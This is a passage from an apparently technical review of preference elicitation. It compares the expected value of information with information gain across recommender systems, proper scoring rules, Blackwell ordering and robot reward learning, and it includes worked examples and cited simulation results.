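Chajewska and colleagues instead estimate how much utility the user would lose, on average, by accepting the current recommendation rather than the one that is truly best for them, and stop when this expected loss falls below a threshold. The expected loss equals the ceiling described above, the value of knowing everything. In the earlier flatmates example, a one-step rule stops at once, but the expected loss is 2, so a system with a threshold of 1 would keep asking questions. Boutilier had noticed this weakness of one-step rules, and researchers in Bayesian optimisation have since argued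 about it at length.

Later work on recommender systems has kept the simple stopping rule. Vendrov and colleagues suggest using EVOI to decide when to stop asking questions. The simulated recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) keeps asking as long as the EVOI of its best question reaches a threshold, then makes a recommendation.

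Stopping rules of this kind need the value of a question and its cost in the same units. *QUIVER* (2026) shows why mixing criteria is awkward. Its program searches for good engineering-style compromises among several objectives. At each step it either evaluates a new candidate or asks a person about their preferences, depending on which has the higher expected benefit per unit of cost. It scores an evaluation by the expected improvement in utility and a question by the expected fall in entropy, treating both as proxies for lower regret. But multiplying every utility by ten, which changes nobody's preferences, would make evaluations look ten times better compared with questions.

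### The best shortlist is also the best question

EVOI takes a lot of computation because the system has to search the whole menu for the best action for every possible answer to every question. A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs to compare. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for choice questions, where the user picks a favourite from a set of *k* items. They give the full theory in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020).

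A set *S* of items has two possible uses. As a shortlist, it ends the conversation, because the user takes their favourite item from it. If the user never errs, its value is

$$R(S) = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \max_{x \in S} u(x; \theta).$$

As a question, it tells the system something, and the system may then recommend anything on the menu:

$$Q(S) = \sum_{x \in S} p(x \mid S)\, \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} EU(a \mid x \text{ chosen from } S).$$

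The EVOI of the question is *Q*(*S*) minus the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking. The theorem is that the best shortlist of size *k* is also a best question of size *k*, so there is no need to trade off offering items the user will probably like against asking a revealing question.

The proof needs two inequalities. To begin with, a set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist:

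$$Q(S) \ge R(S).$$

After the user has chosen *x*, the system can recommend *x* itself, so its best recommendation is at least as good.

Now take any question *S* and replace each option $x_i$ with $x_i'$, the item the system would recommend if the user chose $x_i$. Call the new set *T*(*S*). Offered as a shortlist, the new set is worth at least as much as the old question:

$$R(T(S)) \ge Q(S).$$

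A user who answered the old question with $x_i$ would have received $x_i'$. Offered the new shortlist, the same user can still take $x_i'$, but can also take something better if the list contains it. (Two answers may lead to the same recommendation, in which case *T*(*S*) has fewer than *k* items. The system can add any others, since an extra option never hurts a user who chooses without error.)

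Let *S*\* be the best shortlist. For every set *S* of the same size,

$$Q(S) \le R(T(S)) \le R(S^*) \le Q(S^*),$$

so no question beats *S*\*. Putting *S*\* in place of *S* turns all of these into equalities, so the best set has the same value in both uses.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops, scored on battery life and speed. Two are extreme, at (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), and two are moderate, at (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Half of the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. Each moderate laptop has an expected utility of 0.55 and each extreme one 0.525, so a shop that lists its two highest-scoring products will show the moderate pair. As a shortlist, this pair gives each customer a utility of only 0.6. As a question, it leads to a utility of 1, because an editor will pick the faster machine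 and an executive the longer-lasting one, and the shop can then recommend the right extreme laptop. Replacing each option with the recommendation that follows it gives the extreme pair, which yields a utility of 1 as either a shortlist or a question. The example also shows that the converse of the theorem is false, since a best question can be a poor shortlist.

So a shop gains nothing, at least in a single round, from asking about products it does not sell, because the replacement step exchanges any imaginary products in a question for real ones without losing value. This is convenient, since behavioural researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical products. But the theorem doesn't compare choice questions with other kinds. An assistant could, for example, ask whether a toddler lives in the house. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik,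 Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking whether the user would like something more thought-provoking than the films on the screen. Such questions may be worth more than any choice between items, or easier to answer.

The practical benefit is speed. To score a shortlist, the system doesn't have to search the menu after every answer, which cuts the work by a factor equal to the number of items. Viappiani and Boutilier also show that the value of a shortlist has diminishing returns: an extra item adds less to a longer list. A program can therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever item helps most, and (with utilities that are not negative) it will reach at least

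$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible value. That is 75% for pairs and never less than 63%.

This guarantee applies to the total utility of the recommendation, not to the improvement from asking, so it is weaker than it looks. In another of their examples, with five products, the best pair is worth 0.674 as a question. The best recommendation without any question is worth 0.55, or 82% of that, so even a question that gave the system no information would satisfy the guarantee.

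### What happens when people choose badly

Real users sometimes pick the wrong item. Viappiani and Boutilier find that the theorem still holds for sets of at most *k* items if every wrong option has the same small probability of being chosen. The theorem has to allow sets smaller than *k* because, when users make these errors, a longer list gives them more chances to choose wrongly.

Under the logistic response model the result is only approximate. When one option is better than the other by *z*, the user loses *z* by choosing wrongly, and does so with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta z})$. The expected loss is

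$$\frac{z}{1 + e^{\beta z}},$$

which is small both for close calls, where a mistake costs little, and for obvious ones, where mistakes are rare. It is largest, at about 0.279/β, when *z* is about 1.28/β and the user errs 22% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best shortlist of two, used as a question, falls short of the best question by no more than this amount.

How reassuring the bound is depends on the noise. In the example with five products, utilities lie between 0 and 1. With β = 10, the same pair is both the best shortlist and the best question, and asking about it adds 0.112 to the expected utility of the recommendation. With β = 1, the best question adds only 0.020, and the best shortlist, used as a question, adds a quarter of that, 0.005. The bound is then 0.279, about 14 times the gain from the best question.

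Viappiani and Boutilier also ran simulations with real catalogues, including 187 student flats described by ten features. When simulated users compared pairs of flats without error, the greedy method found the user's favourite after roughly 10 to 15 questions, only slightly more than an exact search for the best pair needed. With three flats per question and logistic noise, the greedy method needed about 5 questions at β = 20 and 12 at β = 5. Choosing the three flats took 98 seconds with the exact method and 0.07 seconds with the greedy one. On a catalogue of 506 Boston homes with noisier answers, the greedy method got stuck on a second-best home in a few runs. Starting from a sampled set and repeatedly applying the replacement step worked better there.

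These results show that a system can find high-EVOI questions fast enough for a live conversation. They provide little evidence about whether EVOI beats information gain, because the alternatives tested in the Bayesian simulations were random questions, lists of the highest-scoring items and other ways of approximating EVOI. The simulated users also came from the system's prior distribution, which is the best case for any Bayesian method.

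### Without a prior: minimax regret

A system with no database of earlier users may not have a credible prior. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, and Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, keep the focus on the decision but drop the probabilities. The system keeps only the set Θ of parameters that fit the answers so far. The maximum regret of an action is the most the user could lose by accepting it:

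$$\text{MR}(a) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\, \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}}\, \big[u(b; \theta) - u(a; \theta)\big].$$

The system recommends the action with the smallest maximum regret, and it chooses questions that keep this regret low even after the least helpful answer.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the same theorem holds in this setting, so the shortlist with the lowest maximum regret is also a best question. In the example with five products, the safest single recommendation is a middling product that no user would rank first, with a maximum regret of 0.5. The best pair excludes that product and consists of two others with different strengths. It lowers the maximum regret to 0.07, whether the user takes one of the two or only says which is better.

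In simulations with the student flats and three options per question, the system needed about 35 questions to bring maximum regret to zero, which proved that its recommendation was best. Its recommendation was already the user's true favourite after about 25. With five options per question, the figures were 20 and 10. A rule that always listed the three flats with the lowest individual regret took about 50 questions to reach the same proof. The method takes every answer as true. Viappiani and Boutilier name its inability to deal naturally with noisy answers as its main limitation, which is serious because people often contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison.

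### The objection that people cannot state a utility

Critics of the decision-theoretic approach say that people can't state their utilities, and much of the evidence comes from the approach's own supporters. Chajewska and colleagues note that different interview methods give very different utilities for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct their preferences while deciding, so a person may have no finished utility function to report.

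In preference elicitation, a system can choose the question that most improves its decision without anyone having to state a utility function. The user compares a few items, and the system acts on a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. The designer does have to supply the set of options the system will choose from and a model of how the user's answers depend on their preferences. But a method based on information gain also needs the response model, and it can do without the set of options only by treating every parameter as worth learning about.

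A designer who avoids stating a utility still uses one implicitly. An assistant that ranks heater questions by entropy behaves as if a bit of information about colour were worth as much as a bit about safety. Chaloner and Verdinelli derive the D-optimal design from particular utility functions, much as Bernardo did with information gain. Müller and colleagues argue that investigators running trials make value judgments with or without a formula. They say the need to write one down "is a feature, not a problem", because the investigators' colleagues can then see the judgments and dispute them.

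This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that an explicit utility will be a good one. A designer who writes down the wrong menu or the wrong payoffs may direct every question to the wrong topic, while using entropy at least spreads the questions around. In some settings, there is also no single right utility. Müller and colleagues point out that a clinical study has many stakeholders with different goals, and that it is unclear whose utility the design should use.

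## Information gain as a special case of expected utility

Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* showed that information gain is a special case of expected utility. Statisticians have since extended the result to nearly every loss function. The two traditions can therefore be treated as one method with different loss functions, though someone still has to choose which loss function to use.

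### Reporting a belief as an action

The only decision Bernardo's experimenter makes after seeing the data is which probability distribution *q* to report for the unknown quantity θ. Suppose their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true value, $-\log_2 q(\theta)$. An assistant that believes the probability of a safety need is 0.2, and reports that number, loses 2.32 bits if the user has a need and 0.32 bits if not. Its expected loss is 0.72 bits, the entropy of its belief. Reporting 0.1 instead would raise the expected loss to 0.79 bits, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 1 bit.

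The same holds for any belief *p*, because the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,[-\log_2 q(\theta)] = H[p] + \sum_\theta p(\theta) \log_2 \frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The Bayes act is therefore to report the posterior, and the Bayes risk is the expected entropy after the answer. Subtracting that from the prior entropy gives the question's EVOI, which equals its EIG.

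Bernardo needed two conditions to single out the logarithm. The first is that the payoff must be strictly proper, meaning that an experimenter expects a higher payoff from reporting their actual beliefs than from any other report. A payoff equal to the probability *q*(θ) would fail this condition. An assistant that is 80% sure the user has no safety need would expect 0.68 from reporting honestly and 0.8 from claiming to be certain.

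Many payoffs are strictly proper, so Bernardo also required the payoff to be local, meaning that it may depend on the probability the report gave to the truth but not on how the report divided the remaining probability. The Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the reported probabilities and what happened, is proper but not local. If a forecaster gives red a probability of 0.6 and the answer is red, the Brier loss is 0.24 when they split the remaining 0.4 evenly between blue and green, and 0.32 when they put it all on blue. The log loss is 0.74 bits in both cases.

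From there the logarithm follows in a few lines. Let the payoff be $f(q(\theta))$ for some smooth function *f*. The experimenter maximises $\sum_\theta p(\theta) f(q(\theta))$ while keeping the reported probabilities adding up to 1, so at the best report $p(\theta)\,f'(q(\theta))$ has to be the same for every θ. Properness puts the best report at *q* = *p*. With three or more possible values of θ, this forces $x f'(x)$ to equal a constant *A* at every probability *x*, and the only functions that satisfy this are logarithms. If the payoff may also depend directly on θ, its general form is

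$$u(q, \theta) = A \log q(\theta) + B(\theta).$$

*B*(θ) does not depend on the report, and its average is the same before and after the answer because the posteriors average to the prior. The expected gain from a question is therefore *A* times its EIG.

Locality is harder to justify than properness, as a blog post about the result, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, acknowledges. Suppose a user's ideal room temperature is 20 degrees. One report gives 20 a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest between 19 and 21, while another gives 20 the same probability and divides the rest between 10 and 30. A local payoff treats the two reports as equally good, although anyone who has to set the thermostat would much rather have the first. Locality also imposes no restriction when θ has only two possible values, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.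 Bernardo's conditions therefore do not single out the logarithm for a yes-or-no question such as the safety need.

Relaxing locality slightly leads to a quite different rule. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie, 2019) keeps Bernardo's set-up but allows any strictly proper score. One of these, the Hyvärinen score, depends on the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the reported density at the true parameter value, instead of on its height. An experimenter who uses it maximises the expected trace of the Fisher information matrix, which sums the data's sensitivity to each parameter.

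This rule is quick to compute, but it can choose badly. In the earlier example with two weights and two ratings, it gives the same score, 2, to rating speed twice and to rating speed and comfort once each, whereas information gain favours the second plan. Doubling the unit of the speed weight changes the scores to 8 and 5, so the rule then favours rating speed twice. Prangle and colleagues saw the same fault in realistic problems, where the rule sometimes placed every observation at a single time point. To fix this, they add an imaginary critic who re-expresses the parameters in the way least favourable to the experimenter's design.

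### Every loss has its own entropy

Nothing in this argument requires the action to be a report. In 1962 DeGroot proposed replacing Shannon's entropy with a general measure of uncertainty, and one way to get such a measure is to start from a decision. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define the generalised entropy of a belief as the smallest expected loss that anyone holding it can achieve:

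$$H_\ell[p] = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\ell(a, \theta).$$

With this definition, the expected value of information takes the same form as expected information gain:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = H_\ell[p(\theta)] - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H_\ell[p(\theta \mid y, q)].$$

The table gives the generalised entropy for three standard losses and for the heater purchase. For the purchase, the loss is the regret from buying the wrong heater, which is 6 for buying A when the user has a safety need and 4 for buying B when they don't. In the last two columns, squared error treats each yes-or-no matter as 0 or 1.

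| Loss | Action | Best action | Generalised entropy | Safety need (probability 0.2) | Colour (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Report a distribution | The current belief | $-\sum p \log_2 p$ | 0.72 | 1 |
| Squared error | Name a number | The mean | Variance | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Zero-one loss | Name one value | The most probable value | $1 - p_{\max}$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Regret from the purchase | Buy A or B | The heater with the higher expected utility | $\min\{6p,\ 4(1-p)\}$, with *p* the probability of a need | 1.2 | 0 |

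A truthful answer removes all the uncertainty, so each number in the last two columns is also the value of asking that question under that loss. All three standard losses rank colour above safety, so a designer who replaces Shannon entropy with variance or error rate, hoping to find a question more useful for the decision, would still ask about colour.

The last row also explains why the safety question in the heater example was worth most when the probability of a need was 0.4, even though Shannon entropy peaks at 0.5. The purchase has its own generalised entropy, made of two straight lines that cross at 0.4, where it peaks.

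Philip Dawid showed in 1998 that, under some technical conditions, a statistician can also work backwards from a concave entropy to a loss that produces it, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) recounts. For a yes-or-no quantity, the statistician draws the entropy as a curve over the probability of yes, from 0 to 1. Each tangent to the curve becomes one action. The tangent's height at the right-hand end is the loss from that action if the answer is yes, and its height at the left-hand end is the loss if the answer is no. A concave curve lies on or below all of its tangents and touches one at every point, so taking the lowest tangent at each probability reproduces the curve.

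This construction recovers the log loss from Shannon's curve, where the tangent at probability *q* reaches $-\log q$ at one end and $-\log(1-q)$ at the other. It also recovers the two heaters from the heater curve. Compared with the choice between two heaters, the log loss describes an unusual choice. Shannon's curve is smooth and has infinitely many tangents, so the matching menu has infinitely many actions, each best for exactly one state of belief.

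### Which measures of uncertainty qualify

Asking a question should not, on average, increase a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity with finitely many possible values, DeGroot proved that a measure meets this condition for every possible experiment exactly when it is concave, meaning that a blend of two beliefs never has less uncertainty than the average of their separate uncertainties. Concavity matters because the belief before a question is a blend of the beliefs that may follow it.

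Bect and Zhu (2026) prove in *Uncertainty functionals revisited* that concavity is necessary but not sufficient for quantities with infinitely many values, such as most utility weights. Statisticians had long assumed that it was sufficient. In one of the paper's counterexamples, adapted here to a thermostat, a user's ideal temperature is an unknown distance above or below 20 degrees, and the assistant's belief about it is a smooth curve symmetric about 20. The measure of uncertainty sums *p*(1 − *p*) over every exact temperature, where *p* is that temperature's probability. Each exact temperature has probability zero under a smooth curve, so the measured uncertainty is zero. If the user then says that the ideal is 1.7 degrees from 20, but not in which direction, two temperatures remain, each with probability ½. The measured uncertainty rises to ½, although the assistant has learned a great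 deal.

A measure that comes from a loss cannot fail in this way, because someone with more information can always ignore it. So the safest way to get a valid measure is to start from a decision. Bect and Zhu also show that when θ has finitely many values, every non-negative concave measure is the smallest expected loss in some decision problem, if losses can be infinite. Similarly, according to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the economists Frankel and Kamenica proved in 2019 that any concave measure that is zero under certainty equals the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem, possibly one with infinitely many actions. When θ has infinitely many values, nobody yet knows whether every valid measure comes from a decision problem.

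### The equivalence theorem in both directions

In 2026, Rossa and colleagues combined these ideas for whole questioning plans, in which each question may depend on earlier answers. They note that Lindley and Dawid had considered only single design decisions. Their theorem compares two ways of scoring a plan. The first, expected posterior uncertainty, is the generalised entropy expected to remain after the last answer. This entropy comes from a proper scoring rule, which is a loss for reported distributions under which honest reporting is an optimal policy. The second, expected future loss, is the loss the experimenter can expect from taking the best action after the last answer.

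In the direction from uncertainty to loss, the theorem applies to uncertainty measured by any proper scoring rule. If a decision's smallest expected loss equals that uncertainty at every belief, then a plan that minimises the expected posterior uncertainty also minimises the expected future loss for that decision. At least one such decision always exists, namely choosing which distribution to report, with the score as the loss.

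Any decision loss can be turned into a measure of uncertainty by using it to score a forecaster. The forecaster reports a distribution to a client, the client takes the action that would be best if the report were correct, and the forecaster's penalty is the client's loss. The forecaster then has no reason to lie, so this is a proper scoring rule, and its generalised entropy is the client's smallest expected loss. The rule need not be strictly proper. In the heater shop, reporting a 10% chance of a safety need and reporting a 30% chance both lead the client to choose heater A, so the two reports always receive the same penalty.

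The proof assumes that the expected losses are finite and that a best action exists for every belief. It also assumes that the experimenter takes that best action. Iqbal and Rainforth show that the equivalence can fail when somebody else acts by a fixed rule.

Equivalent criteria can differ in how hard they are to compute. Action-BED, by Rossa and colleagues, works with the loss directly and so avoids the nested simulations that information gain often needs. The theorem does not cover some reasonable criteria. Worst-case criteria, such as minimax regret for systems without a prior, do not average over a belief. Ginebra points out that some valid measures of the information in an experiment cannot be written as prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty.

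### Decisions with a logarithmic loss

For some people, the log loss measures a practical loss. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of data compression, where a message to which the sender assigned probability *q* takes about $-\log_2 q$ binary digits to transmit, so a bit of information saves a digit. Their other example is the gambler John Kelly studied in 1956, who reinvests all winnings and wants wealth to grow as fast as possible. Side information raises the growth rate by exactly its mutual information with the outcome, which is another name for EIG. A gambler who learns the result of each fair coin toss before betting at even odds gains one bit per toss and doubles their money each time.

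*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) gives a case in which information has a price in money. An investor has exponential utility, $-e^{-\gamma w}$, where *w* is wealth and γ measures aversion to risk. Asset values and the signal about them are jointly Gaussian. The investor would pay at most *I*/γ for the signal, where *I* is the mutual information between the signal and the asset values, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). At γ = 0.001 per dollar, a bit is worth 693 dollars whichever assets it concerns. The investor can take a position of any size in every asset, and so can use any information about asset values. The assistant in the heater shop has only two possible purchases and can use very little of what it might learn.

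In biology, the logarithm gives only an upper bound on the value of information. *The fitness value of information* considers organisms that divide their offspring among several forms suited to different environments. A cue that perfectly predicts the environment raises the long-run growth rate by at most its mutual information with that environment, whatever the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten adds the same constant to the logarithm of growth with and without the cue, so the cue's value doesn't change. In the heater shop, the same change raises the value of the safety question from 1.2 to 12.

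### When one question is better for every decision

Someone who doesn't want to commit to a loss could look for questions that are better under all of them. Blackwell's ordering, in which the worse question is a blurred copy of the better one, picks these out. Write $P(y \mid \theta)$ for the answers to one question and $P'(y' \mid \theta)$ for the answers to another. The first question is at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, if some random procedure *G* turns its answers into answers with the same probabilities as the second's:

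$$P'(y' \mid \theta) = \sum_y G(y' \mid y)\, P(y \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The procedure may not depend on θ, so it can only add noise. By Blackwell's theorem, such a procedure exists exactly when the first question is at least as good as the second for every prior and every decision. Iqbal and Rainforth state the theorem for finitely many values of θ and bounded losses. The earlier example of a reliable and an unreliable answer about colour illustrates one direction. The other direction, which is harder to prove, is that if no added noise turns the first question into the second, the second is better for some decision.

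Ginebra also describes a version of the theorem in terms of beliefs, in which one question is at least as informative as another exactly when it lowers every concave measure of uncertainty by at least as much. Blackwell's ordering therefore ranks two questions only when all the generalised entropies agree, and they often disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise of known size, Ginebra cites a test by Hansen and Torgersen: one design is at least as informative as another if its $X^\top X$ minus the other's is never negative in any direction. If one plan rates speed twice and another rates speed and comfort once each, neither passes this test against the other. The first plan is better for someone who cares only about speed.

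Two questions about the same fact can be impossible to rank. Suppose half of the users with a safety need have a toddler, and no user without a need has one. Every user with a need would leave the heater running unattended, and so would half of the others. The assistant can ask about either the toddler or unattended use. Having a toddler proves that a user has a safety need, while a user who would never leave the heater unattended has none. Adding noise to the answers to one question cannot reproduce the information from the other.

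| Question | Information about the safety need (bits) | Gain if A is worth 0 to a user with a need | Gain if A is worth −90 to a user with a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a toddler live with you? | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Will the heater run unattended? | 0.17 | 0 | 1.6 |

With the original payoffs, the assistant would buy A without asking, and only proof of a need would change that choice, so the toddler question is the useful one. In the second shop, where A is dangerous, the assistant would buy B, and only proof that there is no need would change that choice. The toddler question has the higher information gain in both shops, but it is worthless in the second because it can't prove that there is no need. Measuring information about the safety need alone was enough to pick the right question earlier, but it isn't enough here, because the right question also depends on the payoffs.

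### How much a bit can be worth

Information gain does limit the value of a question from above. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves the limit in three steps. To begin with, suppose that all utilities lie within a range of width *M*, and measure how far an answer *y* moves the belief by the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}_y = \tfrac12 \sum_\theta \big| p(\theta \mid y, q) - p(\theta) \big|.$$

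Moving the belief by this amount changes the expected utility of any action by at most $M \cdot \text{TV}_y$, so it changes the expected utility of the best action by no more than that.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_y$ between the posterior and the prior, measured in nats: $\text{TV}_y \le \sqrt{D_y/2}$. Finally, the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), and the average of $D_y$ over the answers is the EIG. Together these give

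$$\text{EVOI}(q) \;\le\; M\, \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\text{TV}_y\right] \;\le\; M\, \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\sqrt{D_y/2}\,\right] \;\le\; M \sqrt{\text{EIG}(q)/2}.$$

In the heater example, *M* is 10. The safety question yields 0.50 nats, so the bound is 5.0, and its actual value is 1.2. The colour question yields 0.69 nats, so the bound is 5.9, but its actual value is 0. Because of the bound, a question that yields almost no information is worth almost nothing, but a question that yields a lot can also be worth nothing, like the one about colour.

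The bound cannot be made much tighter in general. Suppose a system must guess which of two equally likely options a user prefers, and receives *M* for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that is right 60% of the time raises the expected payoff by 0.1*M*. Such an answer carries 0.02 nats, for which the bound is 0.1003*M*. Weak answers can be this valuable when a decision is evenly balanced, so the bound falls slowly as information shrinks. In practice, the bound rarely rules out a question. In the heater shop, the assistant could use the bound alone to reject a question costing 0.5 only if it knew that the question would yield less than 0.007 bits.

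A definition by the Russian physicist Ruslan Stratonovich gives a tighter limit. As *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) explains, he defined the value of an amount of information as the highest expected utility that any signal carrying that amount could produce. When the user answers the safety question wrongly one time in five, the answer carries 0.18 bits and is worth 0.32. The square-root bound for 0.18 bits is 2.5, but the best possible signal of that size would be worth only about 0.50. That signal would flag about half of the users who have a need and about 4% of the others. The ordinary question misses fewer real needs, but it is worth less because it raises many more false alarms.

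The designer can also tighten the bound by measuring only information about whatever the loss depends on, which is all that the proof in *Search as Computation Allocation* needs. In the heater shop, the loss depends on the safety need. The colour question yields no information about that need, so the bound for that question drops from 5.9 to 0. But the chosen quantity has to determine the size of the losses, so knowing which heater is better for a user is not enough if the designer also needs to know how much better it is.

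### The choice of loss

Shannon entropy has a decision-theoretic meaning even for someone who never reports a distribution. Every choice between two actions that depends on a yes-or-no fact has a threshold *c*, the probability at which the better action changes. Up to a scale factor, its generalised entropy is $\min\{(1-c)p,\ c(1-p)\}$. The heater purchase has a threshold of 0.4 and a scale factor of 10. The Shannon entropy of the fact, in nats, is a weighted sum over all possible thresholds:

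$$H[p] = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{c(1-c)} \min\{(1-c)p,\ c(1-p)\}\, dc.$$

An assistant that chooses questions for their information about the safety need acts as if it did not know which purchase was coming. It prepares for every threshold but gives the most weight to extreme ones, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. A threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score, by contrast, weights all thresholds equally.

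This lets critics test the case for information gain. A company that will use the same answers for many unforeseen products may well face a wide range of thresholds, and a designer with no better guess could defend the logarithm on other grounds, such as that it gives the same result however the parameters are expressed. An assistant in a shop with two heaters faces one threshold and gains nothing by preparing for others. Designers with partial knowledge can put the weight on the thresholds they expect, such as those between 0.3 and 0.5, and still have a valid measure of uncertainty. Once both sides accept the equivalence, they disagree about which loss to assume, and that depends on what people will do with the answers.

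## Reward learning that aims at behaviour instead of parameters

When a robot learns a reward function, the decision that follows the questions is usually a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. Computing a question's EVOI would mean planning a new policy for each possible answer, and planning a single policy can take hours. Several groups of roboticists have looked for ways to choose questions that need less computation but still take the decision into account. They aim to learn the reward only as far as it changes behaviour.

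### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Many reward functions make the same behaviour best. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what the robot should do. It does change the answers the logistic response model predicts, because larger differences in reward make mistakes less likely. A system that seeks information about all the parameters may therefore use questions to learn how consistently the person chooses.

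Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds the change in that number to the reward for each step:

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here *s* is the state before the step, *s′* is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a trajectory of *T* steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If Φ is zero wherever trajectories end, every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each metre it moves towards a door and loses a point for each metre it moves away, with no discounting. If it starts ten metres from the door, every route there earns ten extra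 points, regardless of length.

Rewards can also differ in ways that don't affect which available option is best. The heater shop sells only white heaters, so users who like red and users who like blue should get the same one. Even when the options do vary in some feature, the best choice may change only when the user's weight on that feature crosses one of a few thresholds. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, and each minute on grass bothers the user as much as *w* extra minutes of travel.

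| Route | Minutes | Minutes on grass | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | below 0.67 |
| B | 12 | 1 | between 0.67 and 2 |
| C | 14 | 0 | above 2 |

Once the robot has determined that *w* is above 2, it can choose the right route. If it were designed to learn *w* itself, it would go on to ask about imaginary routes that separate users whose *w* is 3 from users whose *w* is 4.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found similar steps in the driving simulator that Sadigh and colleagues used. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting driving clustered at a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

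These equivalences differ in how far they carry over to other tasks. Scaling and shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged in any environment, so a robot can always safely ignore those differences. But the colour preference becomes relevant once the shop stocks coloured heaters, and a new route that crosses a little grass could make the best choice differ between users at 3 and users at 4. Much of the argument over behaviour-based methods is about whether a robot should ignore differences that could matter in other tasks.

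### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues' robot asks about the pair of plausible users for whom a mix-up would be worst. It starts by sampling many sets of weights and planning the best path for each. Write $P_\theta$ for the path that is best under weights θ, and $c(P; \theta')$ for the cost of a path *P* to a user with weights θ′. The regret of planning for θ when the user is really θ′ is

$$r(\theta, \theta') = \frac{c(P_\theta; \theta')}{c(P_{\theta'}; \theta')}.$$

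A value of 1.5 means that the user bears a cost 50% higher than necessary. The robot adds the regrets in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probability of each set of weights, given the answers *D* so far:

$$p(\theta \mid D)\; p(\theta' \mid D)\; \big[r(\theta, \theta') + r(\theta', \theta)\big].$$

It shows the user the best paths for the highest-scoring pair, updates its belief after the answer, and repeats. At the end, it plans for the average weights.

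In the example with three routes, suppose every *w* from 0 to 4 is equally likely. The highest-scoring pair is *w* = 0 and *w* = 4. For a user with *w* = 4, route A has a cost of 26 and the best route 14, a ratio of 1.86. For a user with *w* = 0, route C has a cost of 14 and the best route 10, a ratio of 1.4. The robot therefore asks the user to choose between A and C. A choice between B and C would give more information, because half of all users would pick each. After one truthful answer, the expected cost is 13.5 with either question. But the question about A and C lets the robot guarantee a route within one minute of the best, while after the question about B and C its route may be two minutes worse than the best. Choosing questions by maximum regret protects against large mistakes but does not necessarily improve the average decision.

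Dividing by the best possible cost makes the score independent of the scale of the weights, but the score still depends on where the designer sets the zero point for cost. For example, adding ten minutes of loading time to every route shrinks the ratios and can change which pair scores highest, even though it changes nobody's preferences.

Wilde and colleagues compared their rule, maximum regret, with the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per user and 200 repetitions. They measured the error in the weights and the path error, which is how much worse the learned path is for the user than the best path, as a percentage. In the original driving task, with four features, the two rules ended with about the same path error, though information gain learned the weights better. When the task had extra features such as acceleration and distance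 travelled, information gain stopped improving after about six questions, at a median path error of about 5%. With maximum regret, the path error was close to zero in three-quarters of the trials by the eighth question.

The third task gave the clearest result. A mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, which made 19 weights to learn. Both rules learned the weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still had a mean path error of about 15% after eight.

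The questions were also easier to answer, because two paths tend to look different when users who want either one would be very dissatisfied with the other. In the driving task, the simulated users had an average 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain. No real users took part, and Wilde and colleagues list a user study as future work.

### Information about the difference between policies

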